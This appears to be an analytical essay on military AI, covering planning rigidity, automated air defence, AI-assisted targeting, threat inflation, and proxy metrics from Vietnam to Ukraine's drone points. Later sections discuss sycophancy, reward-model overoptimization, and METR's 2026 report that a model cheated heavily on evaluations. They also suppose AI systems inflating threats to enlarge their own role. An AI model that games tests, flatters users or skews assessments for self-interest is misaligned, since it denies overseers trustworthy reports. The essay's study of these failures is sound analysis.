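An AI staff would make it hard for a general to answer, as Moltke did, that a change would take a year of calculation. It could keep hundreds of deployment plans up to date, including ones that nobody expects to need, and work out another while the minister waited.

Even with automated planning, a German general in 1914 could still have objected that the troops were in the wrong place. Germany ran about 11,000 trains to deploy its army, and no software could have brought the men back from the Rhineland overnight. Suppose a new plan takes a year to write and two weeks to carry out. Cutting the writing to ten minutes would remove 96 per cent of the delay, but the remaining two weeks are longer than the nine days between Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia and Germany's declaration of war on Russia.

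Constant replanning also makes coordination harder. A battalion commander relies on knowing where the neighboring battalion will be in the morning. If the plan changed every hour, sometimes only because a model had produced a different output from the same input, units would lose track of one another. To prevent this, commanders would probably freeze the plan for a day at a time, which would bring back some of the old rigidity.

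Flexible plans might also tempt leaders to mobilize more often. If Trachtenberg is right, Nicholas hesitated partly because he knew that mobilization meant war. A leader who believed he could recall his forces at any moment might send them to the border as a bluff, and the other country couldn't tell that he was bluffing.

### Responses that run before anyone reconsiders

At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that a space-based interceptor might have to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch. A cabinet can't deliberate that quickly, so it has to choose its response in advance and let the machine carry it out. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Michael also agreed with Senator Joni Ernst that the department's directive on autonomous weapons had not kept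 up.

The Patriot air-defence system had mixed results in Iraq in 2003. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile aimed at the battery's radar, the battery received no identification signal from the aircraft, and the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The British inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed. A day or so later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile that hit the radar.

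In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, describes what followed the Tornado's loss. Crews kept their launchers on standby as a precaution. On 2 April a false track of a ballistic missile appeared, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready, meaning only to prepare for a decision. But the system was in automatic mode, so readying the launchers was enough for it to fire. It shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

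Turning off the automation would not have been safe either. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending.

When both sides automate, each system's response can set off the other's. This happened in the stock market on 6 May 2010. According to the two American regulators who investigated it, a fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2.32 pm. Its program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other firms' programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. In one 14-second period, high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but together ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.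 The Dow Jones index fell to about 9 per cent below its opening level.

At 2:45:28 p.m., the futures exchange's software stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied, and most shares had recovered by about 3 p.m. The cause of the crash is still disputed, though prosecutors later linked it to a London trader who had placed fake orders. The pause worked because every trader used an exchange with the authority to impose it, but two hostile armies have no shared authority that could impose a pause on both.

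Suppose two countries each have ten alert levels and a rule to go one level above the other. A false alarm puts the first country at level one, the second goes to two, and after nine reactions one of them is at level ten. If human staffs take six hours over each reaction, this escalation takes 54 hours, which gives the two governments time to talk by telephone. If software takes five seconds, the escalation takes 45 seconds. But if the rule is only to match the other side, both countries stop at level one however fast they react. Ministers should therefore worry about the rule at least as much as the speed.

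*Governing Acceleration*, an essay by an Oxford undergraduate in the Oxford Political Review, proposes deliberate delays for high-risk decisions and human review whenever a conflict is about to escalate. In the model, if the first country alone waited ten minutes before each of its four reactions, the escalation would take about 40 minutes instead of 45 seconds. The delay would help even without an agreement with the enemy. But it would leave that country one level behind while it waited, which is dangerous if the attack is real.

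### The pace of targeting in 2026

AI-assisted targeting has already sped up decisions that humans formally make. At a hearing on military AI held on 16 September 2026 by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that AI had cut the time for decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Military Times, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). The person approving a strike may lack the time or information to challenge the recommendation.

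Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA made a similar argument. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment warned against blaming AI for every problem, because it can also help verify intelligence and spot changes in images. He asked how far the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Without figures from such checks, nobody outside the military can tell how often operators reject an AI recommendation or how often they should.

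The strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, dominates this debate. On 28 February, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school. UN and Iranian officials say at least 168 people died, most of them children, although other counts are somewhat lower. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval installation. It had once been inside the compound, but had been walled off for years and had its own website. A preliminary American assessment found the United States at fault, according to an unnamed official quoted in OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026).

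The causes are less certain, because the Pentagon had not published its investigation by mid-October. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that officials intended to withhold it until after the elections, while the Pentagon said the inquiry was continuing. The account below comes from unnamed officials who described the investigation's findings to journalists.

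Those officials told Bloomberg that outdated intelligence, cuts to the teams that protect civilians and too much reliance on AI had all contributed. An analyst had reportedly noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database (as relayed in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*). The database kept listing the site as military. Some staff reportedly expected Palantir's Maven system to catch such errors. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault.

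CNN's sources describe a different failure, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They said the targeting platform did warn staff to recheck old intelligence, but staff ignored the warnings for "expediency". Both accounts could be true of different people or different parts of the system. Better software might help if people relied on a check that Maven didn't make, but adding warnings might not help if staff ignored the existing ones.

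There is no public evidence that an AI system chose the school without human involvement. The head of US Central Command, which carried out the strike, has said that humans kept the final decision on targets. It is also unknown whether a slower process would have caught the error, since the wrong entry had gone uncorrected for years when there was no time pressure.

The pace of targeting could still have mattered. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which also relays Bloomberg, reports that Maven helped cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Rechecking 1,000 targets for ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people, and a large military has enough staff for that. According to the same officials, none of the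 Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists had reviewed the Minab site, so the time AI saved was apparently not used to check it.

Software may be easier to correct than a staff's habits. After the strike, Palantir reportedly added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the function said it had already found some. If it works, every user could have it at once, whereas retraining thousands of analysts would take months.

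### Measuring rigidity

These cases suggest that automation makes planning less rigid and execution more so.

| Technology | Rigidity it removes | Rigidity it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Planning software | Dependence on a single plan because alternatives take too long to prepare | Little, unless commanders freeze plans so that units can coordinate |
| Automated responses | Slow reactions to situations that designers foresaw | Commitment to a response before anyone can reconsider it |
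| AI-assisted targeting | Long delays in revising target lists | Old errors that reach a strike before anyone rechecks them |

An exercise could measure the net effect by timing how long a force takes to cancel or redirect an operation under way. At a moment the staff don't know in advance, someone playing the minister would order the force to stop completely, spare one kind of target, or switch to a different objective. Referees would record how long the order took to reach every unit, how many unwanted actions happened in the meantime, and how soon the force could carry out the new plan. A force that hits 1,000 targets a day hits one every 86 seconds on average, so it would hit about 21 more during the half hour an order might take to arrive.

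An exercise that tests an automated force should score stopping and redirecting separately. On 1 August 1914 the German army could call its men back from Luxembourg but supposedly could not send them east. Mysyshyn told the hearing that tests should include realistic time pressure and check whether operators can interrupt a system. The exercise should also include broken communications and an opponent with automated responses, since a force that stops quickly when tested alone may not stop when another system keeps provoking it.

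Human and AI staffs should get the same orders. Whenever either staff said a change was impossible, a second team would get the same data and a day to find a way to make it, so that the minister would have something like Staab's charts before a war. The referees could also check the AI system for self-interest by comparing how often it called changes impossible when they would shrink its own role and when they would not.

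## Would AI threat assessments exaggerate the danger?

Even a minister who can stop an operation in time needs to know whether the danger used to justify it is real. Ministers learn most of what they know about foreign forces from their own military and intelligence agencies, some of which gain money and standing when the danger looks large. Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the evidence available at the time supports. An estimate that proves far too high was not necessarily inflated, because honest people with poor evidence also make mistakes.

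### Why militaries might inflate threats

Van Evera argues that agencies can mislead a government more easily about defence than about most domestic matters. Farmers and grain traders would soon notice if a ministry misreported the harvest, but hardly anyone outside government can count another country's missiles. Secrecy stops outsiders from checking, and technical complexity makes them depend on the military's experts. The Soviet military told the country's civilian analysts so little that for a long time they had to use Western figures.

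President Kennedy once told aides that he couldn't believe what the military was telling him about Vietnam and had to read the newspapers instead. But the newspapers may not have been much of a check, since studies from the 1970s found that about three-quarters of the stories by reporters covering the Pentagon and the State Department came from government sources.

Van Evera lists eight misperceptions that militaries tend to spread. They exaggerate how hostile other states are, how readily third countries will side with an aggressor, how easy conquest is, how much a country gains by striking first, how soon its chance to act will pass, and how valuable conquered territory would be. They understate the costs of war. They are too pessimistic in peacetime about how a war would go, and too optimistic once they are fighting one. All eight make force look more necessary or more useful. A model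 trained on military writing could absorb them, as officers do through blowback.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and within weeks it launched Sputnik. That December, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviets could have 500 such missiles in service some time between mid-1960 and mid-1961. Senators including Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson challenged the Eisenhower administration over what became known as the missile gap.

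By August 1960 the agencies agreed that the Soviet programme was not a crash effort, but they disagreed sharply about its size. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, a declassified intelligence estimate, gives their forecasts for mid-1963, and the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives those for mid-1961. The actual numbers, which analysts worked out later in the 1960s, are from *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter (1975).

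| Forecast made in August 1960 | Soviet launchers, mid-1961 | Soviet launchers, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| Actual number | 4 | 91 |

The order of the forecasts fits the services' interests. The Air Force ran the bombers and land-based missiles that a large Soviet threat would justify, while the Army and Navy were content with a much smaller nuclear force. Parkinson and Potter count 36 dissenting footnotes in the August estimate and conclude that the footnotes "supported the short-term interests of the individual services".

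The Air Force also withheld some of its evidence. Early in 1960 it briefed the other agencies using a long list of suspected launch sites, but had not shared the data behind it. The chairman of the committee reviewing the evidence, himself an Air Force colonel, had to send his own service what amounted to a summons. A working group then examined about 95 suspected sites. It could confirm only the known test range and rated none of the others as even probable.

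Satellite photographs largely settled the argument. The first usable ones of Soviet territory came back in August 1960, and by the summer of 1961 better ones had revealed two missile complexes. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the CIA and the British, had already called the missile gap a hoax. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented, estimating that the Soviets had about 50 in mid-1961, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

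### How much was honest error?

Institutional interest explains the order of the forecasts better than it explains their size. Even the Army and Navy predicted more than twelve times the true number for mid-1961. The CIA, which had no missiles to buy, predicted nearly 38 times the true number. The State Department's intelligence chief, who also had no missile budget to defend, expected the Soviet programme to run above the CIA's figure. The Navy's low forecast also fits the theory poorly, because the Navy was building the Polaris missile submarines and a Soviet force able to destroy air bases would have been an excellent argument for them.

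Howard Stoertz, who had worked on the estimates, defended them in a 1968 paper included in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). Analysts could see the Soviets testing a powerful, reliable missile but could not see most of the possible deployment sites. They decided that the missiles might have been deployed even though they had no evidence of it. They didn't know that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had apparently chosen to field only a few of these cumbersome missiles and wait for a better design.

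Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, dictated a note in February 1961 that is in the same file. He said the evidence on deployment was so poor that analysts would have preferred to give no numbers, and would have refused to give any if the weapon had been less important. Officials who plan defences need a figure most urgently when the danger is grave, even if the evidence is weak.

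Military planners may need a deliberately high estimate of the threat. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap, because analysts were now estimating what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. Someone protecting a bomber base has good reason to ask what the enemy could build. But if a senator repeats the answer as the likely number, the public hears a much more alarming claim than the analysts made.

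In an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Stoertz recalled that the agencies had mostly agreed until around the end of 1959, when new information led them to revise their views. Institutional interest may therefore have contributed less to the first overestimate than to the Air Force's slowness to abandon it.

Some of the highest forecasts were inflated. In August 1960 the Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the direct evidence was negative and that setting it aside led to "unrealistic over-estimation". CIA analysts had estimated that 500 missiles might require as many as 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had found signs of them. The Air Force's position in September 1961 is even harder to defend, because the agencies had photographs by then.

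American analysts also underestimated the Soviet threat. In their September 1961 estimate, the agencies concluded that Soviet planners seemed to want more medium-range missiles than previously supposed. In March 1963 the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) found no sign that the Soviets were trying to "even match" the United States in intercontinental weapons. By the early 1970s the Soviets had more intercontinental missiles than the Americans did. The analysts may have been right about Soviet plans in 1963, since those plans could have changed later. Even so, if agencies always inflated threats, we would not expect such a reassuring estimate in the middle of the Cold War.

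### When a false alarm is the right answer

An AI warning system could mislead a government about danger even if it had no interest in doing so. Suppose an attack is under way in 1 of every 1,000 cases the system examines. The system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of harmless cases. In 100,000 cases, it will catch 99 of the 100 attacks and raise false alarms in 999 of the 99,900 harmless cases. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms will be real, so the chance that any given alarm signals an attack is 9 per cent.

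Raising the alarm may still be correct even when an attack is unlikely. Suppose the system's designers score a missed attack as 99 times worse than a false alarm. If the chance of attack is 1 per cent, the expected penalty is 0.99 for both staying silent (0.01 × 99) and raising the alarm (0.99 × 1). At any higher probability, the system does better by raising the alarm. At 9 per cent, the expected penalty is about 8.9 for staying silent and 0.9 for raising the alarm.

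A president who sees the word "attack" on a screen may mistake it for the system's conclusion that an attack is under way. The word means only that the system has calculated a chance of attack high enough to justify a warning, and about ten of every eleven such warnings will be false. If a second sensor with the same error rates, but independent errors, also gave the alarm, the chance of a real attack could rise to about 91 per cent. A leader who treats the first alarm as near-certain has no reason to wait for the second sensor.

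The scoring also depends on what people do after an alarm. If a false alarm only makes a crew check its radar, it is reasonable to treat it as a minor error. If it leads to a missile launch, a false alarm could be as bad as a missed attack, and the threshold for raising one should be far higher. A single threshold for both decisions will be wrong for at least one of them.

A command's interests can still affect its warnings through the threshold it chooses for raising an alarm. An air-defence command that gets the blame for missed attacks, but not for the panic that false alarms cause, might score a miss as 999 times worse than a false alarm. The threshold would then fall to a 0.1 per cent chance of attack, which is the chance before the system has looked at any evidence. Every calculation would be correct, but the alarms would make the command look indispensable.

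### What tests of AI models suggest

To use a probability, a leader needs to know whether the system is calibrated, meaning that events it rates at 20 per cent happen about 20 per cent of the time. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that, after the first stage of training, the model's confidence in its answers to exam questions closely matched how often they were correct, but the match became worse after the further training that turned the model into an assistant. *ForecastBench* (Karger et al., 2024) found that expert forecasters predicted future events better than the best models of the time. Newer models have replaced all of these, and exam questions are a poor guide to forecasting a rival's plans. The GPT-4 result still shows why a military should measure calibration again each time a developer retrains a model.

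Models also tend to agree with the person using them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) documented this in five AI assistants and found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that flattered their views to a correct one. Training on people's ratings can therefore reward agreement. In 1960, such a model might have supported either the Air Force's estimate of 700 Soviet launchers or the Army's estimate of 200, depending on which general asked. It might also have understated the threat to a minister hoping for good news.

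In the nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, every prompt about arms control or acquiring nuclear weapons included a local official's opinion. Because the models never saw a version without the opinion, the results cannot show how much it influenced their answers.

Threat assessments may also depend on which country is being assessed. Jensen and colleagues cite an evaluation based on United Nations Security Council records in which models generally favoured Western nations and disfavoured Russia. A model with that leaning might classify a Russian exercise as preparation for war and a similar French one as routine. But Russia's recent record would give an honest analyst reasons for suspicion too, so unequal treatment doesn't prove bias. A better test would be to give the model identical troop movements and histories under invented country names, and measure how much its estimate changed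 when real names replaced them.

### How far people defer to the machine

A biased assessment does less damage if the officials who read it are ready to doubt it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide within seconds whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice, some of it wrong, labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people who knew a little and fell to 16 per cent among those who knew most. The advice was often right, so changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake, but the pattern suggests that a little knowledge can make people trust a system too readily.

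Soldiers may weigh advice better than the public does. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in 2025 and compared them with 702 young, university-educated members of the public from the earlier survey. The cadets changed their answers after advice 14 per cent of the time, against 23 per cent for the public. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested as when they described it as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the public.

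Kahn and colleagues think that military education may explain the difference, but say they can't prove it. A simpler explanation may be that the cadets had less reason to change their answers, since they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly in the practice rounds and the public only 52 per cent. Horowitz himself told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

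A minister reading an estimate of a rival's intentions also cannot check it by eye, as people can when identifying an aircraft from its silhouette. Greater accuracy does not solve the problem, because earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more errors of over-reliance with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Officers might therefore be least prepared to question a warning system that had been right for years. Horowitz (2026) raises the case of an algorithm that identifies missile launches but was trained on too little data. No real data exist for a large nuclear attack.

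People can also exaggerate a threat when they distrust a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### How AI assessments could be better

An AI system can do something that would have helped in 1960, which is to give a probability for each suspected launch site instead of a list. If each of the 95 sites had a 5 per cent chance of being real, the expected number of real sites would be about five, although a list of 95 looks like evidence of a huge programme.

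An AI system can also repeat an assessment under different assumptions. Most of the 1960 forecasts assumed that the Soviets would widely deploy the missile they were testing. A second run could have assumed that they would wait for the next one, and comparing the results would have shown how much the forecast depended on a guess. After the agencies dropped that assumption in September 1961, they forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963. The actual number was 91. Satellite photographs were the main reason for the improvement. A computer in 1960 would have had the same poor evidence as everyone else, and its output might have looked more certain than Kent's note.

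Officials can also check a system's forecasts against what happens, if they ask it enough questions. Suppose it gives a 20 per cent chance to each of 200 separate events, such as a rival moving a squadron to a particular base within a month. If the forecasts are accurate, about 40 of the events should happen. If only 20 do, the system is almost certainly exaggerating. With only 20 forecasts, two events instead of the expected four would prove very little. Nobody can test a warning of nuclear war this way, so confidence in it has to come from the system's record on smaller questions, which may not show how accurate it is on larger ones.

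### Records that would settle the matter

A useful record of each assessment would include the exact question, the system's probability, the evidence it had and the date by which the answer should be known. Officials should save all of this before anyone learns the outcome, including for cases in which the system reported no danger. They should record the alarm threshold, and who chose it, separately from the probability. An office that gains nothing from a larger reported threat should keep the files.

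The record should also include every edit people make to the system's assessment before it reaches the minister. If the system estimated a 10 per cent chance of attack and staff wrote "likely" in the briefing, the staff introduced the exaggeration. The record should also show how the government responded, because a country that planned to attack may give up when its target mobilizes, and the warning will then look false even though it worked.

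Officials should also record who would have gained from a higher estimate. Suppose that events the system rated at 30 per cent happened 30 per cent of the time when its own role was not at stake, but only 10 per cent of the time when a warning would have enlarged that role. This would be good evidence of parochialism in the system itself, provided that staff had not altered the estimates and the errors did not depend on which command had requested the estimate. If the system overstated every danger by about the same amount, regardless of who benefited, investigators should look first at its training and at how its designers scored missed attacks.

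To confirm the cause, investigators could rerun a saved version of the model on cases that were not in its training data, changing who would benefit from the assessment. The number of missiles the Soviet Union had in 1961 would be a poor test case, because almost any model today would have learned the answer in training.

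## Would AI-run forces pursue the score instead of the mission?

During a war, ministers also need to know whether they are winning. Nobody can measure that directly, so armed forces rely on proxy metrics such as enemy dead, captured territory or working vehicles. These become unreliable when promotions, budgets or training depend on them, because there are usually ways to improve the number without getting closer to victory. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to collapse once governments use them for control.

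Developers train AI systems by rewarding high scores, so a machine might be even more likely than an officer to raise its score at the mission's expense. A force without careers might therefore still distort its numbers, even if officers distort theirs only to protect their careers.

### Counting the dead in Vietnam

In Normandy in 1944, Allied commanders could follow their progress on a map. Daddis (2009), in *No Sure Victory*, explains why this didn't work in Vietnam, where there were no front lines and holding ground didn't show that the enemy was losing. The US Army needed other measures of progress, and its orders also encouraged it to count bodies. At a summit in Honolulu in February 1966, officials told General William Westmoreland, the American commander, to wear down enemy forces as fast as they could put men into the field. He could hardly tell whether he was doing so without an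 estimate of enemy losses.

Daddis argues that the Army in Vietnam measured more than bodies, contrary to the popular account. According to an article in War on the Rocks that draws on his research, headquarters collected more than 180 metrics, and Westmoreland was wary of the body count. The body count did more harm in the field, where commanders relied on it too heavily and it created perverse incentives.

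Many of the other numbers measured the Army's effort. During Operation Attleboro in autumn 1966, American aircraft flew more than 1,600 sorties and dropped 12,000 tons of ordnance. Those figures were little help in judging who controlled the villages, where the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas, had much of their political strength. Crane (2012), in a review of *No Sure Victory*, agrees with Daddis that the system "mistook effort for progress". He adds that the team writing new American counterinsurgency doctrine in 2006 found that choosing metrics was its hardest task.

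Operation Speedy Express shows what could go wrong in the field. In the Mekong Delta between December 1968 and May 1969, the 9th Infantry Division claimed 10,899 enemy dead for 267 Americans killed, according to Type Investigations (2008). It captured only 748 weapons, or about one for every 15 deaths it claimed. The official Vietnam War Commemoration site gives nearly the same figures.

The Army said that fighters had dropped their weapons into canals, that helicopters and night patrols had done much of the killing, and that some guerrillas had no weapons. Critics thought many of the dead were civilians, and the Army's inspector general later estimated 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties. Neither explanation fully accounts for the missing weapons on its own. Even if 7,000 of the dead were civilians, the division would have recovered weapons from fewer than one in five of the rest. Some fighters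 probably lost their weapons in the water, and some of the reported deaths may never have happened.

The weapons count therefore can't establish how many civilians died, but it gave the Army a good reason to investigate. The Army got another in May 1970, when a soldier from the operation wrote to Westmoreland and compared the division's conduct to a My Lai massacre every month. David Hackworth, who had commanded one of the division's battalions, blamed the civilian deaths on its leaders' drive for the highest body count in the country.

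In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general turned political scientist, sent an anonymous questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam. Frank Jones, of the US Army War College, reports that 64 per cent replied. Of those, 61 per cent said body counts were "often inflated", and 55 per cent considered the ratio of enemy to American dead a misleading measure of progress. The generals who didn't reply may have disagreed, but those who replied had little reason to make up problems in their own army.

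History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* quotes one general who wrote that "many commanders resorted to false reports to prevent their own relief". Kinnard once overheard a colonel tell a general that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find. The general replied that brigade commanders were not, implying that the colonel could be replaced.

### Certifying the impossible

Armies also depend on proxy metrics in peacetime, when they count training sessions and working vehicles to judge whether they are ready for war. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) describes how US Army officers came to routinely falsify reports of these figures. A 2002 study had found that company commanders were supposed to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. Even a commander who wasted no time could complete only about 86 per cent of the training, but the Army rarely accepted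 a report of less than 100 per cent.

Officers told Wong and Gerras how their units met requirements on paper. One squad sent its smartest soldier to take an online course nine times, once for each member. A captain's unit reported for months that 90 per cent of its vehicles were ready, although he believed they would all break down if anyone moved them. Another unit in a war zone met its requirement for sexual assault prevention training by telling platoons over the radio, "Don't touch girls."

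Wong and Gerras spoke with scores of officers but did not survey a representative sample, so their study is better evidence of how the falsification worked than of how common it was. The people receiving the reports often knew the data was wrong. When asked whether units sent in inaccurate data, one Pentagon staff officer answered, "Sure, I used to do it when I was down there."

False ratings could also hide failure in a war. A colonel described how American units, when they arrived, gave allied local forces low ratings, then gave them high ones when the units were ready to leave. If five units in a row did this, headquarters would have five reports of improvement in a force that might not have improved at all.

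### Ukraine's points for kills

Ukraine openly ties its drone units' resources to a score. The units film their attacks and send the video to the defence ministry, where experts check it and award points. The units spend the points on drones and other equipment in an online shop called Brave1 Market. "The more you destroy, the more you receive," Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of the agency that created the scheme, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

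The ministry adjusts the tariff as its priorities change. The early figures below come from a Politico report relayed by Euromaidan Press, and the June 2025 figures come from an article reposted by MEXC.

| Target | Early tariff | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier killed | 6 | 12 |
| Drone pilot killed | Not reported | 25 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 | 8 |
| Rocket launcher destroyed | Up to 50 | 10 |

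A tank was at first worth nearly seven times as many points as a soldier, but later it was worth fewer points than a soldier. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) also reports 8 points for a tank and 25 for a drone pilot. But Hrytseniuk told Janes that a casualty earned 12 points and a destroyed tank 40, so the point values may have changed again, or he may have mixed figures from different versions.

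The scheme has advantages. A unit can choose from more than 800 products and order directly from the manufacturer, while the state handles payment and delivery (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*). About 95 per cent of drone units had joined by the time Euromaidan Press (2026) reported that the scheme had delivered 181,000 items that year. Checking the video also makes it harder to invent a kill than it was in Vietnam. The ministry has tried to reward more than destruction by adding points for reconnaissance, logistics and evacuating the wounded, and says it later extended the scheme to snipers and short-range air defence.

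The Inquirer calls the scheme part of the "gamification of war", and many people will find it distasteful to award points for each death. The scheme also rewards only what a camera can record, so a crew whose presence discourages an attack earns nothing for it. A unit in a busy sector can earn more than an equally good one in a quiet sector, then use its new drones to earn even more. The government limits this effect by also continuing to supply units centrally.

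It is hard to tell how much the incentives achieve. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that raising the points for enemy personnel had "paid off", and reported more than 35,300 Russians killed or seriously wounded in March 2026, according to The Kyiv Independent. *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes 'viral'* reports 18,000 killed or wounded in September 2025, but also that the number of competing units had jumped from 95 to 400 in a month, and more units would record more casualties however many points each casualty earned.

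Fedorov has also set a target of killing 50,000 Russians a month. That may be a sound strategy for a country fighting a larger invader, but like Westmoreland's strategy, it depends on the enemy running short of soldiers first.

An AI planner could follow such a tariff much more literally than a crew does. Suppose one drone in five sent at a tank destroys it, and one in two sent at a soldier kills him. Under the early tariff, a drone earns an average of 8 points against tanks and 3 against soldiers. Under the June 2025 tariff, it earns 1.6 against tanks and 6 against soldiers. A planner told only to maximize points would switch every drone from tanks to infantry on the day the tariff changed, even if a column of tanks was approaching. A human crew in the column's path would probably attack the tanks anyway.

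### When a higher score makes things worse

Researchers have measured this kind of failure in language models. Developers often train a model with a second model, called a reward model, which predicts how people would rate each answer, so its score is a proxy for what people want. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues (2022) studied the effect of optimizing harder for that score. They used one reward model as the "gold" standard in place of human judges and trained other reward models, the proxies, to imitate it. They could then compare a proxy's score for an answer with the gold model's score.

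One way to pursue the score is to have a model write many answers and keep the one that the proxy rates highest. Gao and colleagues found that, with this method, the true value follows the formula d(α − βd). Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the model's ordinary one. The constant α sets how quickly the true value rises at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain.

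With α = 1 and β = 0.1, numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, the true value is 1.6 when d is 2. It peaks at 2.5 when d is 5, falls back to 1.6 when d is 8, and reaches zero when d is 10. Beyond 10, the selected answers are worse than the model's ordinary ones, although the proxy score keeps rising. A decline in true value as the proxy score rises is called over-optimization.

The Vietnam War suggests why the curve might have this shape. A division told to raise its body count can start by looking harder for enemy fighters, which may help the war effort. When it can't find more, the easiest ways to raise the count further are to exaggerate it or to kill people who aren't fighters.

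When developers instead train a model on the score by reinforcement learning, which adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, the true value is d(α − β log d). It reaches zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak, rather than twice, so the decline is more gradual. Larger models gave better answers overall but over-optimized by about the same amount. Penalizing a model for moving away from its starting point did not measurably improve the true value at a given distance.

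These experiments tested written answers, and the answers' "true" value came from another model, so the formula can't be assumed to apply to war. Later work suggests that the problem isn't limited to one training method. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve in methods that don't use a separate reward model. Correcting for one known flaw, a preference for long answers, did not remove the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

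It is less clear how much human feedback would keep AI-run forces from pursuing the score instead of the mission. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of feedback data but did not find an explicit law for its effect. This matters for armed forces, which have few real wars to learn from.

### Cheating in 2026

When METR, a research organization that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than it had in any other public model tested with the same set-up (METR, 2026). It was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model can complete half the time.

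METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it treated the cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports a time horizon of about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, METR's usual rule, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World. METR considered none of the figures robust. A defence ministry that saw only the highest estimate would have thought the model's time horizon was about 24 times as long as the lowest estimate.

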